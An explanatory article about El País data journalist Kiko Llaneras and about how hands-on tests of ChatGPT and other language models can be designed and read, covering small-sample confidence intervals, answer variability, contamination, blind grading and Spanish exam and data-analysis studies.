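# Kiko Llaneras's hands-on tests of ChatGPT and other language models

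## Who Kiko Llaneras is and what a hands-on test can measure

Kiko Llaneras is an engineer and data journalist at the Spanish newspaper El País. He has written about large language models since the first months of ChatGPT, the chat service OpenAI launched in November 2022. A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions and follow instructions. The quickest way to find out what a model can do is a hands-on test, in which a user gives it a concrete task, such as an exam question or a puzzle, and judges the answer without the controls of a formal study.

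Llaneras was a researcher before he worked in newspapers. He studied industrial automation and electronics, earned his doctorate at the Polytechnic University of Valencia and taught at the University of Girona. He spent a decade working on mathematical models of bacteria, according to Arias (2024) in *Kiko Llaneras, periodista de datos (El País)*, an interview for a university journalism blog. He also helped found Politikón, an outlet for political analysis, took part in the launch of the newspaper El Español and wrote for the culture magazine Jot Down. He started working at El País in 2016, according to *Kiko Llaneras*, a short biography from Real Instituto Elcano. His 2022 book *Piensa claro* ("Think clearly") offers eight rules for using data to understand the world.

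Llaneras's weekly newsletter had 35,000 subscribers in March 2024, about a tenth of the people who paid to read El País. A month later it won a Spanish prize for innovation in journalism. Carvajal (2024) reports in *‘La newsletter de Kiko Llaneras’ (El País) gana el IV Premio* that the jury liked its use of data to cover complex subjects in simple, conversational language. South Summit's later speaker profile, *Kiko Llaneras*, gives a readership above 42,000 and lists him as head of the paper's data and graphics team.

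### His working rules, applied to a chatbot

In the interview Llaneras describes how his team works, and most of it also applies to testing a language model. The team starts out sceptical of easy answers and obvious explanations, and looks for data. One good poem or botched sum is too little evidence for the easy answers that a chatbot is brilliant or a fraud. The obvious explanation for a correct answer, that the model worked the problem out, may also be wrong, because its training text may have included the same problem and its solution.

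He told Arias that the team's "great manual" is the scientific method, and that journalism differs from academic research mainly in the time available. He accepts that work done in a hurry will not always be reproducible, but wants it to be verifiable and open to scrutiny. A chatbot test can easily meet that standard if the journalist publishes the exact prompt (the question and any instructions given to the model), the name of the model, the date and the full answer. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a poor answer is due to a weak model or a badly worded question.

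Llaneras treats his team's answers as partial and provisional, and signals this to readers with words like "could" and "perhaps". In forecasting, he also puts numbers on his uncertainty. He would rather give a party's probability of a majority than an exact number of seats, and he favours making yearly predictions with numbers attached and counting the hits and misses afterwards. This seems the most useful habit to bring to testing a chatbot, because it means deciding what counts as a pass before seeing the answer. With a test of only ten questions, readers also need to know how uncertain the result is, which "perhaps" doesn't tell them.

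He also writes for the person he was two weeks earlier, before he had read up on the subject. This keeps him from talking down to readers, and he says it helps him see which discoveries are the most surprising. But if a tester tries thirty prompts and writes up the five most surprising answers, readers will mistake the model's extremes for its ordinary behaviour. Llaneras also says that two weeks of reading do not make him an expert. To grade an answer in medicine or law, he would need an official answer key or a specialist.

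### From text prediction to a graded answer

In *Por una mirada híbrida*, an essay on the sciences and the humanities, Llaneras (2023) wrote that language models "se entrenan por refuerzo" (they train by reinforcement) and learn a bit haphazardly. Reinforcement is a later stage of training, and the first stage is text prediction. Developers collect a vast body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model processes a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the right token would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this for an enormous number of tokens.

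The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet at being helpful. For example, it may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations, then use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, human raters or an automatic scorer grade them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For newer models, developers also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code.

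The finished product still works with probabilities, so a tester who asks the same question twice can get different answers. If an exam was in the training text, the model may answer it from memory.

The test has four steps: choose the task, write the prompt, run it and grade the answer. Each involves decisions that can change the score. For example, in an early Spanish study, *Analysis of ChatGPT Performance in Computer Engineering Exams*, Rodriguez-Echeverria, Gutiérrez, Conejero and colleagues (2024) collected real exams from 15 software-engineering subjects at one university and gave them to the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT. That version could not read images, so they replaced diagrams with written descriptions. They also split long questions into parts and put unrelated multiple-choice questions in separate conversations so that one would not influence the next. ChatGPT answered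 129 of 230 questions correctly, or 56%, and by their count passed 8 of the 15 exams.

Those figures describe a model that is now four years old. The authors point out that OpenAI improved ChatGPT's mathematics on 30 January 2023, about six weeks after the version they used.

### Few questions

Suppose a model gets 7 of 10 questions right. Its score is 70%, but what a reader wants to know is its true success rate, meaning the share it would get right over a very large number of similar questions. Statisticians express the doubt as a confidence interval. A method for 95% intervals should produce ranges that contain the true rate in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the test. For right-or-wrong questions a good choice is the Wilson interval. With *n* questions, an observed share *p* and *z* = 1.96, it is

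$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 7 right answers out of 10, the interval runs from about 40% to 89%. A model that fails more often than it succeeds could get that score, as could one that is nearly always right. For 70 out of 100, the interval runs from about 60% to 78%, which is much narrower but still 18 points wide.

The more familiar textbook formula, *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable on short tests. If a model gets 10 out of 10, that formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the methods on 80,000 simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a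 simple Bayesian method did well even on the short tests.

Such a small test also makes it hard to compare models. If a newer release gets 9 of the same 10 questions right, its interval runs from about 60% to 98% and overlaps most of the older model's. The newer model may well be better, but two more correct answers aren't enough to show it.

Llaneras recommends napkin arithmetic in his essay, and a test's margin of error can be estimated that way by dividing one by the square root of the number of questions. The margin is roughly 32 percentage points either way for ten questions and 10 points for a hundred. This estimate is crude, but it would prevent most overconfident headlines. It also assumes that the questions are something like a random sample of the task, and no formula can correct for it if they aren't. Ten riddles picked because chatbots tend to get them wrong only measure how the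 model does on such riddles.

### Answers that vary between runs

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and a person who asks only once sees just one of them. To find out how much this matters, Rodriguez-Echeverria and colleagues asked ChatGPT 147 of their multiple-choice questions a hundred times each, starting a new conversation every time. For 58 of the questions (39.5%), the most frequent answer differed from the one ChatGPT had given in the original test. Thirty answers went from right to wrong, 17 from wrong to right, and 11 from one wrong option to another.

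Chance probably doesn't account for all 58. For the repeated runs, the authors used OpenAI's programming interface instead of the chat window and told the model to reply with only a letter. That instruction alone may have lowered its accuracy, since it kept the model from working through the problem in its reply.

One question gives cleaner evidence, because the authors report all hundred runs. It asked about a short program with a module called *intercambiar* ("swap") that, despite its name, did not swap its two values. ChatGPT chose the wrong option in 63% of runs and the right one in 24%, so a journalist who asked once would have had about one chance in four of reporting a success. When the authors changed only the module's name, to the meaningless *foo*, ChatGPT chose the right option in 69% of runs. The wording of a question can therefore matter as much as luck, and a careful tester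 would try different wordings and repeat each one.

Asking a question repeatedly shows how stable an answer is, but not whether it is correct. On some questions, ChatGPT gave the same wrong answer all hundred times.

### Contamination

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training text, which can inflate the model's score. Published exams are an obvious risk. One remedy is to use unpublished questions, as Sánchez Salido, Morante and colleagues did at UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university, for *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams* (2025). Their collection, UNED-ACCESS 2024, has 1,003 multiple-choice questions in 11 subjects, from entrance exams for students over 25. The university does not normally release the answers.

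The researchers ran 12 models on these private questions and on 2,822 comparable ones from MMLU, a widely used public benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). The models' scores on the two sets were almost perfectly correlated (0.98). Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model on the private questions, scored 0.79 on them and 0.78 on the public ones, on a scale where random guessing scores zero.

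The correlation shows that the models kept roughly the same order, which would also happen if contamination had raised all their scores by a similar amount, so it doesn't establish that contamination hardly matters. The private questions may also have been easier, or not wholly private. The authors occasionally found scanned exams online with the right answers marked in pen, and they say they did not measure the actual level of contamination.

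Three of them, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, then replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers", which became the correct choice (*None of the Others*, 2025). To answer correctly, a model has to reject every other option and can't simply recognise a familiar answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on the public questions and about 50% on the private ones. The larger fall on public questions is consistent with contamination.

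The fall varied widely between models. On the private questions in Spanish, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a relative of the model behind the first ChatGPT, went from 68% correct to 10%. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in early 2025, went from 93% to 79%. GPT-3.5's result is far below what guessing would score, so a failure to reason can't fully explain it. The researchers suggest that models had learned that "none of the others" is seldom the right choice. The changed questions are also harder, and the study did not give them to people for comparison. Still, o3-mini's accuracy fell far less under the same change, and stronger models have been released since.

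Recall is a problem even when the test questions were not in the model's training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that popular benchmarks contain many items that can be answered by recalling a definition or fact. A history exam may fairly test recall, but passing it is poor evidence that the model can handle a new problem. A journalist without a private question bank can write new questions or use an exam held after the model's training ended.

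### A grader who knows

Multiple-choice questions have an answer key, so it makes little difference who marks them. Grading essays, summaries and jokes takes judgment, and knowing that a machine wrote the text can raise or lower the mark. One grader may be impressed that a program can write a sonnet at all, while another looks for the clichés that chatbots are known for. In most hands-on tests, the same person chooses the task, writes the prompt and grades the result, often with a story already partly in mind.

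Rodriguez-Echeverria and colleagues dealt with part of this. They didn't mention ChatGPT when they asked teachers for their exams, so nobody could pick an exam to make it look good or bad. They also left the grading to each subject's own teachers. That separates the tester from the grader but does not by itself make the grading blind, which would require someone to mix the machine's answers with students' answers and remove the names. A newspaper could easily do the same with a column or a summary by having a colleague mark a few human texts and a few of the model's without knowing which are which.

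## ChatGPT and GPT-4 on exams, puzzles and writing, 2022 to 2023

In February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT launched, Llaneras gave his opinion of the new language models in an essay for the magazine Letras Libres. The essay makes a general argument, with no graded tests and no mention of ChatGPT by name. No article in which he graded a model's answers in 2022 or 2023 was available, so the exam results below come from other people's studies.

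Llaneras thought the jump in ability was evident. The models understood instructions much better than the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, and could answer a question, summarise a text, correct code or create an image. He also thought that expectations were probably inflated.

To show how high expectations were, Llaneras cited a survey that asked hundreds of experts for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of human-like AI. Half of them named a year before 2061, and 90% named a year within the next century. He concluded that we might live to see it. His caution was justified, because an expert who answered 2061 thought it just as likely that human-like AI would not exist by then.

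### Six fingers and good colours

Llaneras wrote that image generators couldn't count and painted hands with six fingers, yet chose colours, textures and styles "con más armonía y gusto que yo" (with more harmony and taste than I do). He took this to mean that the new AI was more organic, imperfect and biased, and perhaps creative, rather than a cold calculating machine or a set of rigid "if a then b" rules. He expected it to disrupt the humanities at least as much as the sciences.

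The failure is easy to check by counting fingers, although Llaneras doesn't say how many images had this error. Judging the success is more subjective, and he was comparing the machine with himself. A professional illustrator might have been less impressed.

Text can have the same mixture of good style and basic mistakes, but the mistakes are harder to spot, since a wrong date in a well-written paragraph doesn't stand out as a sixth finger does. In *Flujo de opinión en cinco diarios en los 100 primeros días*, a study of Spanish press coverage, González-Arias and López-García (2023) note that ChatGPT's errors can go unnoticed because its language is so correct and fluent.

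### Giving orders to Excel

Carmen Torrijos, a computational linguist at the communications company Prodigioso Volcán, suggested to Llaneras that some tasks might soon no longer require programming. People were already using services that need little or no code to design websites, analyse data and build their own applications. Llaneras expected AI to speed this up and thought it promised to be "la interfaz perfecta" (the perfect interface). He imagined telling Excel aloud to convert a column to euros, calculate a weekly average or translate something into Catalan. He thought more people would program if it became easier.

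Those commands would make good tests, but they are harder than they sound. Converting a column to euros requires choosing which day's exchange rate to use, and calculating a weekly average requires choosing how to handle missing days. If the model's output doesn't state these choices, the numbers can look right but be wrong, so a tester would need a spreadsheet with known answers and would also have to check the assumptions.

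He was much less sure about writing, painting and studying. He called it reckless to predict the uses of a new technology, and only advised readers to understand these tools well in case they ended up working with them. He warned that young data scientists who ignored the human side of their algorithms might find themselves working for a philosopher, though only one who knew something about algorithms.

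Governing was the one task Llaneras did not want to hand over to AI. He wrote that it means striking balances, such as weighing the happiness of swimming in the sea against the risk of drowning, or deciding whom a hospital treats first. He found the idea of a scientist or an AI making such decisions for everyone either laughable or terrifying. Better exam results would not resolve this objection, because it concerns who decides.

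### El País in ChatGPT's first year

The essay was part of a wider debate about ChatGPT, which González-Arias and López-García studied in the Spanish press. They collected 176 texts mentioning ChatGPT that five Spanish newspapers published in the 100 days from its launch to 9 March 2023, including 47 from El País. They took the first 106 statements of opinion from each newspaper and sorted them by subject and speaker. ChatGPT's limitations accounted for 21.7% of the opinions and its capabilities for 18.6%. Among the most common complaints were that it made important errors and could not tell true from false. Journalists and ordinary users had found some of the errors by trying it out. The study period ended just before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the complaints were about the older model.

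In El País the balance was reversed, with 25% of opinions about capabilities and 17.7% about limitations. This is weak evidence that the newspaper was more enthusiastic, because the gap is about seven opinions out of roughly a hundred, and the researchers took the first opinions they found rather than a random sample. A clearer difference is that the newspaper's writers voiced half of the opinions themselves, the highest share at any of the five newspapers, so its readers were relying heavily on the writers' judgment.

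Llaneras returned to the subject on 25 November 2023 with an El País article whose headline translates as "Why does OpenAI matter? This is what its artificial intelligence does (today)". The "(today)" fits his habit of treating answers as provisional. In a chapter of *IA, educación y medios de comunicación* (edited by Almazán-López, Cabanés-Cacho and Bumbury, 2024), the linguist Andrés Ortega Garrido quotes a line from the article warning that increasing these algorithms' degrees of freedom "levanta alertas" (raises alarms). Llaneras's main reservation in February had been that people expected too much. Here he is worried about what the systems might do, though one line is too little to show that he had changed his mind.

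To study El País's vocabulary, Ortega Garrido compared 40 of its texts on ChatGPT from the chatbot's first year with a large collection of general Spanish. He found that the words typical of the coverage were mostly negative, with a focus on security risks and lost jobs. Some of the counts behind this finding are tiny, with "catastrofista" (doom-monger) appearing three times and "apocalíptico" four times in about 40,000 words. He describes the 40 texts as practically everything El País published on ChatGPT that year, yet González-Arias and López-García found 47 in the first hundred days by searching for the name. Either he defined the subject more narrowly or his collection is incomplete, so it can't serve as a full list of what Llaneras or his colleagues wrote.

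### Better than the average student, with errors

Exams give firmer evidence of what the models could do. Férnandez López, López-Torres and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT as an Instructor’s Assistant for Generating and Scoring Exams*, tested ChatGPT on four years of university entrance exams. With GPT-4, it consistently had higher average scores than the students, but it made errors in about 20% of its answers.

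Both findings can be true because the average student makes plenty of mistakes too. They support Llaneras's view that the ability was real but that it was too much to expect reliable answers. They don't show how GPT-4 compared with the best students, and some of the exams may have been in its training text.

An error rate of 20% is easy to miss in a casual trial. If errors are independent, about 51% of people who asked three questions would see no mistakes (0.8³). With ten questions, that share drops to about 11%.

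The gap between GPT-4's result here and the older ChatGPT's score on computer engineering exams doesn't measure the improvement between models, because the exams and grading were different.

Results also depend on the subject. In *¿Qué nota sacaría ChatGPT en selectividad?* ("What mark would ChatGPT get in selectividad?"), Javierre, Rández and Rández looked at the Matemáticas II paper from selectividad, the common name for Spain's university entrance exams. They credit ChatGPT with vast knowledge, speed and clearly structured answers, but found that it struggled with complex reasoning and with problems that require detailed steps. A teacher who gives marks for method may still reward such an answer, but it doesn't help someone who needs the correct number. ChatGPT has since run on a series of stronger models, so these weaknesses may not apply to later versions.

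### The medical exam

Two Spanish studies each compared two models on the same questions from the MIR, the multiple-choice exam that ranks doctors for specialist training.

*Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT in Navigating the Spanish Medical Residency Entrance* (2023) compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 across medical specialties and separates theoretical questions from practical ones. That separation is useful because a model could be strong on facts but weak on cases, and a single overall score would hide the difference.

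Cerame, Juaneda and colleagues, in *¿Es capaz GPT-4 de aprobar el MIR 2023?* ("Can GPT-4 pass the 2023 MIR?"), compared GPT-4 with its predecessor on the 2022 and 2023 exams. Using two years makes it less likely that one unusually easy exam will inflate a model's score. It also helps in checking for contamination, which occurs when exam questions appear in a model's training text. The original ChatGPT had information only up to 2021, so neither exam could have been in its training text. A later version might have been trained on the 2022 questions but not those from 2023. If that version scored lower on the 2023 exam, contamination could be the reason, but so could a harder exam.

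## Newer models, data analysis and programming, 2024 to 2026

There were no available El País or newsletter articles from January 2024 onwards in which Llaneras tested a model. The best record of his views in this period is his March 2024 interview with Arias. He talked about what AI could do for data journalists, but didn't report any graded tests or compare models.

He thought the challenge was to find good uses for the technology while it changed so quickly, and that many of these uses were still hard to imagine. Four months earlier he had written that giving algorithms more freedom raised alarms. He gave no sign of withdrawing that concern, but now said that attention to the dangers should not overshadow the potential for new uses and benefits.

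### Turning text and images into data

Llaneras said generative AI makes it easier to turn large volumes of text into structured information. In practice, this means a table with a row for each document and a column for each fact the reporter wants. For instance, a reporter could give a model thousands of parliamentary speeches and have it record each speech's subject and whether the speaker supports a bill.

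Images could be analysed the same way. He gave the hypothetical example of using Google Street View pictures to look for gender bias in the use of public space. A model would count the men and women on different streets at different times of day, and streets where few women appear might have a problem with safety or accessibility. He suggested the same approach could find the parts of a city with the most trees.

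The tree count would be much easier, because trees stay put. People come and go, and a Street View car usually passes in daylight, so a reporter may learn little from its pictures about who is on the street at eleven at night. The model's labels can also add bias. If 500 men and 500 women appear in the pictures of one street, and the model labels 10% of the women as men and 2% of the men as women, it would count 540 men and 460 women. Collecting more pictures wouldn't help, because the model would still mislabel women more often than men.

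Even correct counts wouldn't show why women were absent. Llaneras told Arias that things happen for multiple reasons, and that the core of data journalism is analysis, which means answering specific questions with data and working out what we can and can't learn from it.

He also saw a use in personalised stories, where readers give their age and where they live and get a version that suits them. These are hard to test because no editor can read every version. If each of his newsletter's 35,000 subscribers got their own version and 1% contained an error, 350 people would read something wrong.

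### Checking a model's labels

The usual way to check a model's labels is to have a person label a sample of the same items and compare the two sets of labels. The simplest measure is the share of items with matching labels, but this can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. If 90% of pictures contain no trees, a program that always answers "no trees" will agree with a careful human 90% of the time.

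Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For each label, we multiply the share of items the first coder gave that label by the share the second coder gave it, and *p*ₑ is the sum of these products. For the program that always answers "no trees", the chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of one.

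Calculating kappa requires only counting and simple arithmetic, which makes it a good test of whether a model can analyse data. In *Evaluación de la fiabilidad computacional de ChatGPT*, Goyanes (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.3 Instant on it. He simulated ten sets of labels from two coders, varying the number of items and categories, how common each category was and how often the coders disagreed. He pasted each set into the chat, asked for the percentage agreement, a table of frequencies and kappa, and compared the answers with those from SPSS, a standard statistics program.

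ChatGPT got everything right only on the smallest set, which had 100 items. It made errors on all six sets of 1,000 items and gave no figures at all for the three sets of 10,000 or more, where it returned an error message or rejected the prompt as too long. These are the seven sets for which it gave an answer:

| Items | Categories | Agreement: SPSS | Agreement: ChatGPT | Kappa: SPSS | Kappa: ChatGPT |
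|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2, equally common | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 1,000 | 2, equally common | 0.896 | 0.900 | 0.792 | 0.800 |
| 1,000 | 3, equally common | 0.908 | 0.905 | 0.862 | 0.857 |
| 1,000 | 5, equally common | 0.908 | 0.892 | 0.885 | 0.865 |
| 1,000 | 2, split 90–10 | 0.915 | 0.904 | 0.636 | 0.808 |
| 1,000 | 3, split 70–20–10 | 0.908 | 0.904 | 0.813 | 0.808 |
| 1,000 | 3, equally common, more disagreement | 0.727 | 0.884 | 0.591 | 0.809 |

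Goyanes counted any deviation as an error, but four of the six wrong kappas were within 0.02 of the right value and would rarely change a researcher's conclusion. The other two were too high by 0.17 and 0.22, enough to make moderate agreement look strong. He concludes that ChatGPT tends to overestimate agreement on complex data, but his figures give this little support because kappa was too high in three of the six wrong answers and too low in the other three.

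In most cases ChatGPT seems to have used the right formula with the wrong counts. On the set with a 90–10 split, its kappa of 0.808 is exactly what the formula gives for an agreement of 0.904 and a chance agreement of 0.5. A chance agreement of 0.5 would be correct for two equally common categories, but the real figure for this set was about 0.77. ChatGPT gave the same two numbers for the 70–20–10 set, which would be a strange coincidence if it had counted the labels. Another possible explanation is a copying mistake in the published results.

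With three and five equally common categories, ChatGPT got every cell of the frequency table right but the percentage agreement wrong, even though the agreement is just the sum of the table's diagonal cells divided by the number of items. The prompt may explain the error. Goyanes asked for the percentage first and the table second, and told ChatGPT to leave out intermediate steps. If ChatGPT answered in that order, it had to produce the percentage before it had a table to add up.

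### Writing and running code

Goyanes doesn't say whether ChatGPT ran any code. It seems to have predicted the figures as text, since a correctly written program would not have miscounted 1,000 rows by three or four.

When a model predicts a statistic as text, it processes the pasted rows as tokens and produces the digits that seem most likely to follow. Nothing in this process forces it to count every row exactly once, and the risk of a mistake grows with the number of rows. As a rough illustration, if a model had a 99.9% chance of handling each row correctly and its errors were independent, it would have a 90% chance of getting 100 rows all right, a 37% chance with 1,000 rows, and almost no chance with 10,000.

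A model that can run code works differently:

1. The user uploads a file, and the model reads the column names and the first few rows.
2. The model writes a short program, often in the language Python, that compares the two columns, counts the matches and calculates kappa.
3. A separate piece of software, called an interpreter, runs the program on every row.
4. The interpreter returns the result to the model as text. If it returns an error message instead, the model can correct the program and try again.
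5. The model explains the result to the user.

The model is still predicting text, but now the text is a program of perhaps ten lines, which can be the same length for 50,000 rows as for 100. Programs like this are common in training text, so models are good at writing them. The interpreter does the counting and gives the same answer whenever it runs the same program on the same data.

By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini could run Python inside ChatGPT, according to Dataconomy's *operai cae o3 y o4 mini y pueden pensar en las imagenes* (2025). The SPSS comparison is a year newer, but it mainly shows what can happen when someone pastes in data and asks only for the final figures. Uploading a file and telling ChatGPT to use code might give much better results. Goyanes tested only one prompt and accepts that a different one could have changed the outcome.

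Running code also suits Llaneras's rule that journalism should be verifiable, because a newspaper can publish the program for readers to run themselves. But the program can still contain mistakes. If a survey records missing ages as 99 and the program treats 99 as a real age, the average will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. To catch this, someone has to read the code or work through a few cases by hand.

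### Programmers as editors

Llaneras expected reading code to become a larger part of a programmer's job. When Arias suggested that AI could speed up programming, he answered "100%" and said that everyone who programs was already using it, though this was an impression and he offered no figures. He said programmers no longer had to rely on searching for solutions online because ChatGPT could give them examples written for their own problem. This also made it easier to learn a new programming language.

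Llaneras predicted that programmers would edit code more than write it, but would still need to know how to read and adjust it to make sure it worked and was safe. He left open how much programming people would need to know in the future. A year earlier, he had imagined people giving Excel spoken orders, which would require them to know very little.

An exercise from Spain's open-data portal comes close to both ideas. An analyst studied prices at more than 11,000 Spanish service stations without writing the code by hand, working through a chat interface with a language model and an AI coding system (datos.gob.es, 2026). The portal calls this an "agentic" environment, after agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code interpreter or a browser. The price data are public, so another analyst could write the code by hand and check whether the results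 match.

Models were also getting better at programming. Dataconomy reports that o3 scored 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified, against 49.3% for o3-mini, OpenAI's previous best on that test. The benchmark gives models real problems from software projects and checks whether their changes pass the projects' automated tests. The scores are good evidence on the first of Llaneras's two concerns, whether the code works, but much weaker evidence on the second, whether it is safe, since a program can pass every test and still expose a password.

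Longer programs are harder for an editor to check. A journalist can read a ten-line script in a minute, but an agent can produce thousands of lines in an afternoon. Checking the results against known cases may then be more realistic than reading all the code.

### Infographics and supervision

Llaneras was more cautious about visual work. In 2024 he told Arias that generative AI did not yet offer the control and precision that detailed infographics require. Imprecision is serious in an infographic because a bar that is 10% too tall gives readers a false number. He had made a similar criticism in 2023, when he wrote that image generators chose beautiful colours but couldn't count fingers.

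Llaneras said other visual tools were already useful. Some turned images into 3D models, and others helped make animations, such as one showing the path of the water in a tsunami. He also thought AI could take over tedious jobs like adapting charts to different formats and translating their text, though not yet without human supervision.

A model can draw a bar chart more precisely by writing a program that calculates the height of each bar from the data than by generating a picture of the chart. The bars will then be as accurate as the data. This helps less with a cutaway drawing of a volcano or a building, where there may be no table of data.

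### His limits and later results

Models have improved a great deal since the interview. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of its six problems. Javierre, Rández and Rández had found ChatGPT weak at complex reasoning in their study of ChatGPT and the university entrance exam, and the olympiad result makes that finding out of date. The result doesn't change the limits Llaneras set out in the interview, where he never said that models were bad at mathematics. Olympiad problems also include all the information needed to solve them, while a reporter's data may have missing rows and wrong labels.

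Results on freelance work are more directly relevant to what he said. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

That result fits Llaneras's view that people could not yet hand work over to AI completely. But it covers only the agents of October 2025, and today's may need a different amount of supervision. Even if agents succeeded far more often, clients would still have to check the work to find out which projects went wrong.

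The freelance score averages over many kinds of project, so it doesn't show whether a model can now produce an accurate infographic. Neither result is evidence for or against his claim that programmers must still be able to read code. A newspaper could test that claim by giving the same analysis and the same agent to reporters who can read code and reporters who can't, then counting the errors left in each group's articles.
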